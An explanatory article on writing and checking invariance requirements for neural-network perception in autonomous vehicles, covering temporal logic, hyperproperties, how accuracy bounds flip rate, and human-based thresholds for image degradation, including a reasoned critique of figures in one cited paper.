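# Invariance requirements for learned perception in safety-critical autonomous systems, and how they are written in temporal logic

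## What a requirement on learned perception says, and how invariance differs from accuracy

Autonomous cars, aircraft and robots need a perception component to work out what is around them before they can act. It turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is ahead, a light is red, or the taxiway centreline is two metres to the left. Today this component is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

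Engineers who build safety-critical systems normally write down what each part must do and then check that it does so. A conditional requirement has the form "if this condition holds, the system must behave in this way". It often includes a deadline, and engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An invariance requirement specifies something that must not affect the network's output, such as a shadow on the road, the colour of the car in front, or frost on the lens. An accurate network may not meet its invariance requirements, because it can score very well on a test set and still change its answer when a shadow falls across the scene.

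### No definition of "pedestrian"

A sorting routine must return the same items as its input, in ascending order, and anyone can check any output against that one-line specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) doubted that a complete specification exists for recognising a pedestrian. The software receives a camera image as a grid of numbers, and nobody has a rule over those numbers that picks out the pedestrians and nothing else.

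Rules in words can only partly define a pedestrian. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost surely a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair doesn't fit that description. Anything eight feet tall or more is almost surely not a pedestrian, but that rule doesn't exclude dustbins. The rules also depend on words like "leg" and "torso", which, like "pedestrian", have no definition in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

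Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set, made up of thousands of pictures labelled with the right answers, is not a specification, and their reason seems right. A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite number of inputs, including ones nobody has collected. A training set is finite, may not represent what the car will meet, and tends to contain few examples of dangerous situations. Successful training doesn't count as a check either, because the procedure fits the network to that same set.

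What remains possible is a partial specification, a constraint that every input and its output must meet even though it doesn't settle what the output should be. It has two parts. The precondition is the condition under which the requirement applies. The required behaviour, or postcondition, is what must be true of the output when the precondition holds. For a perception component F:

*for every input x: if x satisfies the precondition, then x and F(x) together satisfy the required behaviour.*

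*Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver et al., 2023) uses the same "precondition implies postcondition" form for neural networks. One of its examples requires that a steering network's output angle never exceed a threshold, whatever the image. This requirement is useful and easy to state, but it covers only a small part of correct steering, since a network that steers straight ahead into a wall still satisfies it.

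### Adding time

Requirements on driving often refer to time, which a formula about one image cannot do. Temporal logic works on a trace, the recorded sequence of states or outputs from one run of a system. Its basic operators are "always" and "eventually", and both can carry a time window. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) define them as follows in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. At a given moment, "eventually within t, q" is true if q holds at some point from that moment to t seconds later. "Always within t, q" is true if q holds throughout that interval. An "always" with no window covers the whole trace.

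The conditional pattern combines the two operators:

*always( p → eventually within t, q )*

Here p is the precondition, q is the required behaviour, and the arrow means "implies". Whenever p holds, q must hold at that moment or within the next t seconds. Dokhanchi and colleagues list this as one of the standard classes of specification and call it request-response.

For example, a camera delivers 10 frames a second, so 0.2 seconds is two frames. A pedestrian is visible in frames 2 to 9, and two detectors process the same recording.

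| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| Detector A reports | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| Detector B reports | | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | |

Each detector finds the pedestrian in 5 of 8 frames, or 62.5%, so a frame-by-frame score does not distinguish them. In the formula, p means "a pedestrian is present", q means "the detector reports a pedestrian", and the time limit is 0.2 seconds. A pedestrian is present in frame 2, so the detector must report one in frame 2, 3 or 4. Detector A first reports in frame 5, 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, and that one late report makes the formula false for the whole trace. Detector B reports in frame 2 and never misses more than one frame in a row, so the formula is true.

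This doesn't make B the better detector. If the requirement were that a pedestrian, once reported, stays reported until he or she leaves the view, A would pass and B would fail in frame 3. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a temporal logic for perception data and gives an example that combines both concerns: a new object must get a class within 1 second and then keep that class until it disappears. In six consecutive frames that the paper takes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detected cyclist is reclassified as a pedestrian in the third frame. Metrics that treat frames one at a time don't measure such changes because they ignore relations between frames. If the rule is too strict for a real detector, the paper suggests relaxing it to require the right class in, for example, 4 out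 of 5 frames.

### Requirements that hold for no reason

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. A trace without any pedestrian therefore satisfies the pedestrian requirement, whatever the detector does. A conditional requirement is vacuously satisfied when it counts as met because its precondition was never true, or because the system never recognised it as true. Dokhanchi and colleagues describe the classic case, in which a modelling error prevents the request from ever occurring. The model passes, which may hide a fault in how the system responds. An older name for this problem is "antecedent failure", which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits to Beatty and Bryant in 1994.

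Learned perception can make this problem worse. Suppose the requirement is "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, brake within 1 second", and the software uses its own detector to decide whether a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses every pedestrian, the precondition is false throughout the trace, and the car satisfies the requirement without ever braking. The remedy is to take the precondition from ground truth, the correct answer for an input, which comes from human labels or a simulator. Ground truth is usually available to a test team but not to a car on the road.

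An easy way to test for the simplest kind of vacuity is to replace the required behaviour with something impossible and evaluate the formula again. If the formula still holds, the precondition never occurred. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* gives the general definition, in which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't affect whether the system satisfies the whole.

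Such mistakes are not confined to beginners. In a survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise plain-language requirements, among them that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed v goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

*eventually within 30 s, ( v > 100 → always within 20 s, v > 100 ).*

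Every possible drive satisfies this formula, even one in which the car stays parked. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy the formula. Otherwise, the speed is over 100 for the full 30 seconds, and the "always" part is true from the start. The respondent should have written "and" instead of "implies". The survey results were preliminary and don't reliably show how common such errors are.

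### Changes that should not matter

Salay and Czarnecki offer another way to constrain a function that nobody can define, which is to list the changes of the input that must leave the output alone. Let g be a change to an image, such as adding a shadow. F is invariant to g if

*F(g(x)) = F(x) for every image x.*

Equivariance is the more general notion. Let g′ be a change to the output. F is equivariant with respect to g and g′ if

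*F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every image x,*

so that a given change of the input produces a matching, predictable change of the output. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. For a numerical output such as a steering angle, exact equality is too much to ask, and a tolerance ε takes its place: |F(g(x)) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

Whether a network should be invariant or equivariant depends on its output as much as on the change to its input. If an image is shifted one pixel to the right, a network that only outputs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" should be invariant to the shift. A network that draws a box around the pedestrian should be equivariant, because the box should also move one pixel.

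Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, test traffic-light detectors with both relations. They add synthetic snow, fog or overexposure to a real photograph and expect the detector to report the same lights in the same states. They also recolour a red light green and expect the original output with only that light's state changed. Across four detection models and two datasets, mean average precision (a standard score that reflects both missed objects and false detections) fell by 39.8% on the altered images. On manual inspection, 27.9% of the altered images looked unnatural, but Lu and colleagues found that these had little effect on the models' performance. They also touch on the problem that a snowflake can cover a traffic light, in which case it is not obviously right to require the same output as before.

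Whether a change is irrelevant is a judgement, and it holds only within limits. It is fair to require a network to cope with blur if people can still recognise a car through it, but the requirement is pointless once people fail too. The judgement is also easier when the change is to things in the scene. A lot of earlier work on neural networks required stability under small changes to pixel values anywhere in the image. Toledo and colleagues want requirements about entities, for example that the steering angle stay the same whatever the colour of the vehicle ahead. Repainting a truck changes many pixels by a large amount, but a driver would treat it the same way.

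### Why one trace is not enough

The definition of invariance applies F to two different images, which limits how the requirement can be written. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "always" and "eventually", can only express properties of single traces. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) explains that whether a trace satisfies such a property does not depend on any other trace.

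No formula of this kind can express invariance to shadows. A network that outputs "yes" for every image is invariant, and so is one that outputs "no" for every image. A formula for invariance would therefore have to accept every trace of both networks, including "yes" on plain images and "no" on shadowed ones. But those are the only traces of a network that outputs "yes" for every plain image and "no" for every shadowed one, so the formula would also accept that network, even though its output depends entirely on whether the image is shadowed.

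Invariance is therefore a two-run property, because judging it requires comparing the traces of two runs. Properties that compare any number of runs are called hyperproperties, a term Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008, according to the survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a trace property as a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces lie in that set. It defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, and a system has it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. Much of the early interest came from computer security, where an observer can often tell whether a program leaks a secret only by comparing runs with different secrets.

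HyperLTL, the subject of *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), extends LTL with explicit quantifiers over traces. In its style the shadow requirement becomes

*for all traces π and π′: if π and π′ show the same scene apart from shadows, then always output(π) = output(π′).*

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) has a fairness requirement of the same form, in which inputs that differ only in one sensitive attribute must get the same class.

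Engineers can return to ordinary formulas in two ways. The first is to fix one image, as Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) explain for the common notion of local robustness in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. The recorded output on the plain image is then a constant, so "the output on every altered version equals this constant" concerns one run at a time. The resulting guarantee covers only that image. The second way is to put two copies of the network side by side, give one the plain image and the other the shadowed image, and treat the pair as a single system with a single trace. This is called self-composition, and Athavale and colleagues use it to check requirements over all pairs of inputs.

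A requirement that covers all pairs of images can be too strict if it is written carelessly. Suppose any two images closer than some small distance must get the same class. Any image can be changed into any other in steps shorter than that distance, and the class may not change at any step, so a network can comply only by giving every image the same class. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by applying the requirement only where the network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, is above a threshold. Images near the boundary between two classes may then get different classes, provided the network's confidence is low there. A requirement about shadows mostly avoids the problem, because adding a shadow does not turn one street into another, at least while the shadow is light enough to leave the street visible.

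### How far accuracy constrains the flip rate

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the output agrees with ground truth. The flip rate is the share of pairs, each made up of an input and its changed version, on which the two predictions differ. The two measures are only loosely related. Suppose two yes/no classifiers, C and D, are tested on 1,000 plain images and on the same 1,000 scenes with a shadow added. Each is 95% accurate on both sets, so each makes 50 errors per set.

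Classifier C gets the same 50 scenes wrong with and without the shadow. None of its answers change, so its flip rate is 0%. Classifier D also gets 50 scenes wrong without the shadow. When the shadow is added, it gets those 50 right and 50 others wrong. Its answer changes in 100 scenes, a flip rate of 10%. Accuracy does not distinguish C from D, because each makes 50 errors on the original images and 50 on the shadowed ones.

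The general rule takes two lines. Let p and q now stand for the error rates on plain and on changed images, and let b be the share of scenes that the classifier gets wrong both times. With two possible answers, a prediction flips exactly when one image of the pair is right and the other wrong, so

*flip rate = (p − b) + (q − b) = p + q − 2b.*

The share b cannot exceed the smaller of p and q, so the flip rate is at least |p − q|. Since b cannot be negative, the flip rate is at most p + q. Both bounds still hold with more than two classes, but a prediction can then also change from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rate can be above zero even when the errors coincide.

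Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the visual tokens in a small model that answers questions about images. Visual tokens are the vectors that represent an image inside the model. On 64 yes/no questions, accuracy was 78.1% both before and after the shuffle, but four answers changed, two from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. On a larger set of 192 questions, accuracy changed by 0.17 percentage points on average, while 4.69% of the answers flipped.

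In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 test images to study a classifier whose input is the weights of a small network that stores the image. Many different sets of weights store the same image, so exchanging one set for an equivalent one should not change the classifier's answer. One such exchange changed 7.3% of the predictions but barely changed accuracy. A larger one changed 22.0%, while accuracy fell from 57.8% to 54.4%. Those two accuracies barely constrain the flip rate, since the bounds allow anything from 3.4% to 87.8%. None of this involves driving, and 64 questions is a tiny sample, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject.

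One measure determines the other only at the extremes. A network that is perfectly accurate on both versions of every scene is invariant, because the shadow doesn't change the ground truth and the network matches it both times. But an invariant network can still be inaccurate. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image has a flip rate of zero under any change and is useless, which is why Cha and colleagues insist on measuring recognition alongside changes in prediction. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) likewise split robustness into producing correct outputs and keeping them unchanged under irrelevant changes, and they note that training for both at once has proved hard.

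### What a test set hides

In the example of C and D, half the images had shadows. A test set collected from ordinary driving may have very few. Suppose that 98% of its images are unshadowed and the network gets 99% of those right, while on the shadowed 2% it gets 40% right. The overall accuracy is

*0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.978,*

or 97.8%. In a set of 10,000 images this means 98 errors among 9,800 unshadowed pictures and 120 errors among just 200 shadowed ones. Curing the problem entirely, so that shadowed images also reach 99%, would lift the headline figure by 1.2 points. Yet if the network would get 99% of those 200 scenes right without the shadow, the lower bound puts its flip rate on them at 59% or more.

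One response is to report results by condition. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) sorts pictures for pedestrian detection into slices such as night, glare, dense crowds and small or distant pedestrians, using simple signals like mean brightness or the height of the box around a person. This avoids averaging across conditions, but it doesn't isolate the cause of a failure. Night and day pictures show different streets and different people, so the streets may cause the errors rather than the darkness. Nanda and colleagues argue that invariance concerns an intervention on the input, and that observation alone cannot determine what an intervention would do. Testing invariance to a shadow therefore requires changing the shadow and keeping everything else fixed.

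Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, did this for lane detection in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 94 editable scenes and added 14 kinds of misleading but natural pattern, such as reflections, tyre marks and shadows, while controlling the rest of the image. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average. Shadows reduced it most, by up to 7.20%. The roads were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues checked their choice of patterns against American and British crash databases, which record shadows as a contributing factor. A fall in accuracy understates how much a detector depends on shadows, because any output that a shadow happens to correct offsets one that it makes wrong.

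### Checking without labels

Comparing F(g(x)) with F(x) requires no ground truth. Software testers call this method metamorphic testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes it as appealing for autonomous systems because it exposes failures through inconsistent outputs on related inputs. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also recommends it when complete labels are unavailable. A fleet's unlabelled recordings can therefore be used for testing. People must still decide which changes are irrelevant, but they do this once per type of change rather than once per picture.

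A flip also gives some information about errors. The two images of a pair have the same ground truth, so if the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. The upper bound therefore implies that the average of the two error rates is at least half the flip rate. For example, a flip rate of 10% means an average error rate of at least 5%, and finding this requires no labelled images. Classifier D's average error rate is exactly half its flip rate. A flip rate of zero gives no such information, since a detector that never reports anything also has a flip rate of zero.

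## Recognising cars in degraded images as well as people do

A requirement that frost must not change a network's answer needs a limit, because enough frost hides the car from everyone. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, based that limit on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. They measured how much image degradation about 2,000 people could tolerate when recognising cars, used the results to write two kinds of requirement, and checked 13 image classifiers against both.

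Until then the usual test was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, frost and other corruptions, at five preset strengths, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The preset strengths make it easy to compare the accuracy of different networks, but they don't correspond to the point at which people begin to fail. Hu and colleagues found that the frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C stop short of that point, while the brightness changes go past it.

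### One scale for frost, blur and noise

The setting of an image filter is a poor measure of how hard the result is to see. The same increase in brightness makes objects clearer in a dark picture but washes them out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore state the limit in terms of visual change (Δv), which compares the altered image with its original.

They build Δv from two existing measures of image quality. Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio (VSNR) is infinite when an alteration is too faint for people to notice. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A VIF of 1 means perfect quality, and a value above 1 means that the alteration improved the picture. For an original x and its altered version x′,

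*Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and otherwise Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′).*

The scale runs from 0, where there is no visible loss, to 1, where nothing of the original is left. In the paper's examples, a brightened image of a car scores 0.507 and a defocused one scores 0.985. VIF suits changes that weaken the image signal locally or add noise to it, including blur and changes in brightness, contrast and colour, but it doesn't suit rotation.

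To decide which changes matter for safety, Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong. Each entry combines a location in the vision process (the light source, the air, the object, the camera or the algorithm) with a property and a way that property can deviate. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus. Hu and colleagues dropped entries that no change to a single image can represent, such as those about timing, which left 954.

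They then took 50 ready-made image changes from ImageNet-C and the Albumentations software library. Of these, 45 matched a checklist entry and 31 could vary continuously in strength. They kept one change per entry, which left eight: RGB shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. Each corresponds to a recognised hazard in the checklist. But because the selection started from existing image changes, a hazard that none of them represents gets no requirement.

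### Where people begin to fail

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern between pictures limited further processing in the brain. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a network fair, so the results describe what people recognise at a glance. For each of the eight changes, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, and five people judged each picture, giving 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals. A second experiment tested four of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures.

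Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the value at which people's performance fell by a statistically significant amount. They did this for accuracy, to get a threshold t_c, and for consistency between the answers on a picture and on its altered version, to get a threshold t_p. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so consistency here means agreement between different people, who would sometimes disagree even without any frost. The baseline for t_p is therefore the agreement on the 5% of pairs with the least visual change.

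| Change | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

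People tolerate large changes to an image. Most of the ImageNet thresholds are above 0.8, far beyond the barely visible changes that much of the earlier work on robustness considered.

The thresholds don't transfer between kinds of pictures. People's accuracy held up under frost levels up to 0.84 on ImageNet, but only up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A manufacturer whose cameras produce different pictures would have to repeat the experiment. The results are more stable within one dataset. Hu and colleagues recomputed the human performance curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference from the full data.

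Individual thresholds still need some caution. The consistency threshold for contrast is 0.28 on ImageNet and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, and it is hard to see why people would tolerate more loss of contrast in blurrier pictures. Each threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, because "does not affect people" means only that the experiment detected no effect. With fewer answers, a drop in performance has to be larger to be statistically significant, so the tolerated range comes out wider.

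### Two requirements, one without labels

Let F be the classifier and y(x) the ground truth for image x. Correctness-preservation is the requirement that

*P( F(x′) = y(x), given Δv(x, x′) ≤ t_c ) ≥ P( F(x) = y(x) ).*

Accuracy on images altered within the range that people tolerate must be at least as high as accuracy on the originals. For tasks other than classification, another performance measure can replace accuracy. Checking this requirement takes labelled images.

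Prediction-preservation is the requirement that

*P( F(x′) = F(x), given Δv(x, x′) ≤ t_p ) ≥ P( F(x′) = F(x), given Δv(x, x′) ≤ ε ),*

where ε is so small that only the least altered pairs fall below it. The left-hand side is 1 minus the flip rate. The network may change its answer under frost only as often as it does under frost that is almost invisible. Checking this requirement takes no labels. Hu and colleagues chose almost unchanged images as the reference because a network always agrees with itself on identical ones, and 100% agreement under frost may be unattainable.

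Both requirements apply only when Δv is within a bound, and both constrain an average over images. They are weaker than requiring invariance for every image, since a network may stop recognising one car when frost is added if it starts recognising another that it had missed.

A small example from the paper uses three pictures, six brightened versions of them, and ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. ResNet50 correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, which satisfies correctness-preservation. It kept its original answer on all three of the least altered brightened pictures but on only five of the six overall (83%), so it failed prediction-preservation.

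The example also shows that the requirements don't set a minimum accuracy on the original pictures, so an engineer would need to add one separately. Human performance determines the range of changes, but the standard within that range comes from the network's own results. A classifier that is right a third of the time can therefore pass the accuracy test, and one that answers "not car" to everything passes both tests.

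### A test that ResNet50 could hardly pass

None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. The calculation for ResNet50 and Gaussian noise shows what that result is worth.

Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 images and added noise within the tolerated range of 0.91. Accuracy was 0.9953 on the originals and 0.9908 on the noisy versions, a shortfall of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. For consistency the shortfall was 0.0011, with a standard deviation of 0.0045. To pass, a classifier's shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less, where 1.645 is the usual factor for one-sided 95% confidence. ResNet50 fails on both counts:

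*accuracy: 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145*

*consistency: 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085*

With a standard deviation of 0.0061, accuracy on noisy images would have to be 0.0100 higher than on the originals to pass. That comes to 1.0053, so even a perfect score would fail. The standard deviation measures how much results vary between batches of 50, so running more batches doesn't reduce it, though larger batches would. The failures on ImageNet therefore result partly from how Hu and colleagues set up the test. Several of the classifiers had a consistency shortfall at or slightly below zero.

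The CIFAR-10 classifiers fell short by more. Under changes of contrast, RLAT lost 8.0 percentage points of accuracy, and its consistency was 10.3 points below its reference. Sampling variation is unlikely to explain gaps that large. Hu and colleagues were not surprised by the failures, because the classifiers' training images did not cover the range of changes that people tolerate.

### The JPEG result does not add up

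Hu and colleagues also argue that checking consistency reveals faults that accuracy hides. Their main example is RLATAugMixNoJSD, a CIFAR-10 classifier that they find accurate but inconsistent on JPEG-compressed pictures. It ranks second of seven on correctness-preservation, with an accuracy shortfall of 2.8 points, but last on prediction-preservation, because it kept only 93.65% of its answers.

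The bounds linking accuracy to the flip rate rule out this combination. The task has only two answers, and both figures describe the same range of pictures because the JPEG threshold is 0.60 for both requirements. The classifier was wrong on 0.58% of the originals and 3.41% of the compressed versions. Its flip rate cannot exceed the sum, 3.99%, so it must have kept at least 96.01% of its answers.

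The published figure for RLAT, which is instead too high, is that it kept 97.73% of its answers. Its error rates were 0.73% and 5.57%, so its flip rate was at least the difference, 4.84%, and it kept at most 95.16% of its answers. The figures for the other five classifiers in the JPEG comparison satisfy the bounds.

The two consistency figures may have been swapped. The paper's text ranks RLAT last for every change, including JPEG, but the table ranks it first on consistency. Swapping the figures would bring RLAT to within 0.05 points of its permitted range but leave RLATAugMixNoJSD about half a point outside. The paper contains at least one other slip, since its text gives brightness thresholds of 0.80 and 0.86 where the table gives 0.87 for both. Rerunning the JPEG test could settle the matter, as the code is public and the page *Requirement checking method* has instructions. Until then,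 the JPEG result is poor evidence that a classifier can do well on accuracy and badly on consistency.

A second example, from ImageNet, is weaker still. Under Gaussian noise, the classifier resnext101_a+d ranks first of six on correctness-preservation but fifth on prediction-preservation. However, the consistency shortfalls of all six lie within 0.0013 of each other, well below the standard deviation of 0.0045 in the ResNet50 calculation. resnext101_a+d also kept 99.7% of its answers, more than any of the others. It ranks fifth because it was also the most consistent on almost unchanged pictures, so it had a higher threshold to meet.

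Accuracy and consistency had little room to disagree in this experiment, because the classifiers were wrong on only about 0.5% of the original pictures. With two possible answers, the bounds that accuracy places on the flip rate are then only about 1 percentage point apart, so a consistency check adds almost no information. The two measures could differ substantially only on a harder task.

### Harder questions

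In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 849 multiple-choice questions. They corrupted each picture in 19 ways at five strengths, without changing the question or the possible answers. On the clean pictures, the models answered between 35% and 67% of the questions correctly.

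Corruption lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and changed between 20% and 29% of each model's answers from those it gave on the clean picture. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, yet changed 26.3% of its answers, the second-highest share of the 13 models. DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 8.9 points but changed only 20.2% of its answers. The choice between these two models therefore depends on whether a smaller loss of accuracy or more consistent answers matters more.

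Averaged across all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 7.2 points, although correctness changed in 16.9% of cases. About 24% of all answers changed, so roughly 7% must have gone from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

These percentages are higher than ordinary questions would produce, because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those on which three other, smaller models were sensitive to corruption. This selection also reduced the share of questions about driving. But it doesn't explain why models that faced the same questions rank so differently on the two measures. For a perception component that must choose among many answers, measuring only accuracy can therefore lead to the wrong choice of model.

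A more capable model is not reliably more robust to image corruption. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images but lost the most accuracy on corrupted ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on corrupted images, likewise found that robustness does not depend simply on parameter count.

### Whether people are still the right standard

Some of the same researchers soon stopped relying on a single threshold. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged accuracy and consistency over the whole scale of Δv from 0 to 1, and compared each network's curve directly with the human one. This prevents a poor network from passing by being equally poor on clean and frosted pictures. They used 14 corruptions, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants, again with an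 exposure of 200 milliseconds.

Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C covers only part of the scale of visual change: 59% for brightness, 44% for frost and 33% for motion blur. For Gaussian noise, it had almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, and some networks changed rank once they filled that gap. On a different task, with 16 possible answers, one network was more accurate than another under Gaussian noise but less consistent.

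No network matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. The networks did better on consistency, with 3 of 21 at least as consistent as people at every level of Gaussian noise. When Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures spread over the range, its average consistency under frost rose from 0.473 to 0.678 and its average accuracy from 0.429 to 0.575. Hu and colleagues had left open whether such training would let a network meet their requirements. It narrowed the gap, but the retrained network still performed below people.

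ImageNet-C is less informative for newer networks, because they learn from enormous collections of web pictures that already contain blur, noise and compression (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *LAION-C*). A good score may only mean that the network has seen such pictures before. Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory.

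The best models performed about as well as the best participant on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. People had more than ten times as long to look as in the 200-millisecond experiments, so short viewing time doesn't explain the result. However, Li and colleagues did not compare people and models on blur, so their finding doesn't show that the gap Shen and colleagues measured on blur has closed.

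A network can also match people's average accuracy while making different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of models and people overlap on the same pictures, on a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, and found values from 0 to 0.4. A network can therefore miss a car that almost anyone would recognise and make up for it on pictures that people find difficult, which does not help the driver. The title of the 2022 paper implies a claim about each picture, but its requirements and the later comparisons with people concern only averages.

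### From classifying to detecting

A car needs to know where the other vehicles are as well as whether there are any. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the requirements to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. They split the task into finding an object and classifying it once found. Precision, the share of reported objects that are right, splits in the same way:

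*detection precision = localisation precision × classification precision for localised objects.*

If neither factor falls when frost appears, their product cannot fall either. A detector that meets both partial requirements therefore meets the requirement on the whole detector. The reverse doesn't hold, because better classification can offset worse localisation.

Scoring localisation and classification separately revealed a difference between two detectors with the same overall score. Both had an average precision of 0.39 when detecting people in PASCAL-VOC, a public set of photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a detector meets a requirement, the first scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second may be preferable for avoiding whatever is in the road, since it is better at finding objects, though it names them less reliably.

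Measuring human performance takes more work for this task because people have to draw boxes as well as choose labels. Reusing answers between tasks that share a step can reduce the time by 33%. Even so, the project's page *Human Experiment* covers only two changes, frost and brightness, compared with eight for the classifiers.

A car maker must also fit such results into its safety argument for the whole system. AMLAS is an established process for building such arguments about machine-learning components. Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) say in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* that it doesn't deal adequately with changes such as frost or dimmer light. Their extension, AMLAS-r, adds an argument that performance stays "reasonably unaffected" by changes in the operating environment.

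## Testing and proving that rotation, brightness or colour leaves the output unchanged

Hu and colleagues' requirements constrain averages, but engineers can also set a stricter requirement for each picture: the output must not change, however far the picture turns or brightens within a stated range. Let T(x; c) be the image x after a change of strength c, such as a rotation by c degrees, and let C be the range of strengths. For a classifier F, the requirement on one image is

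*F(T(x; c)) = F(x) for every c in C.*

For a steering network, the output must stay within a tolerance. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, call a network locally safe if it meets such a requirement on one image, and globally safe if it does so on every possible image. The range C usually contains infinitely many transformation strengths, and checking methods differ mainly in how many they cover.

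### Trying some of the changes

Metamorphic testers try a few values of c on each picture. DeepTest (Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray, 2018), an early tool of this kind for networks that steer cars, altered road pictures and reported a fault when the steering angle changed too much. Toledo and colleagues class it among methods that choose inputs to exercise as much of a network's internal structure as possible.

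A passing test covers only the values of c that the tester tried. Sometimes a few values are enough to reveal a fault. Pei and colleagues found that blurring one picture always changed the classifier's answer once the blurring window exceeded a certain size, so a single test with the strongest blur would have revealed the fault. For brightness, they found no obvious pattern in the settings that failed, so testing only a few settings could easily miss them.

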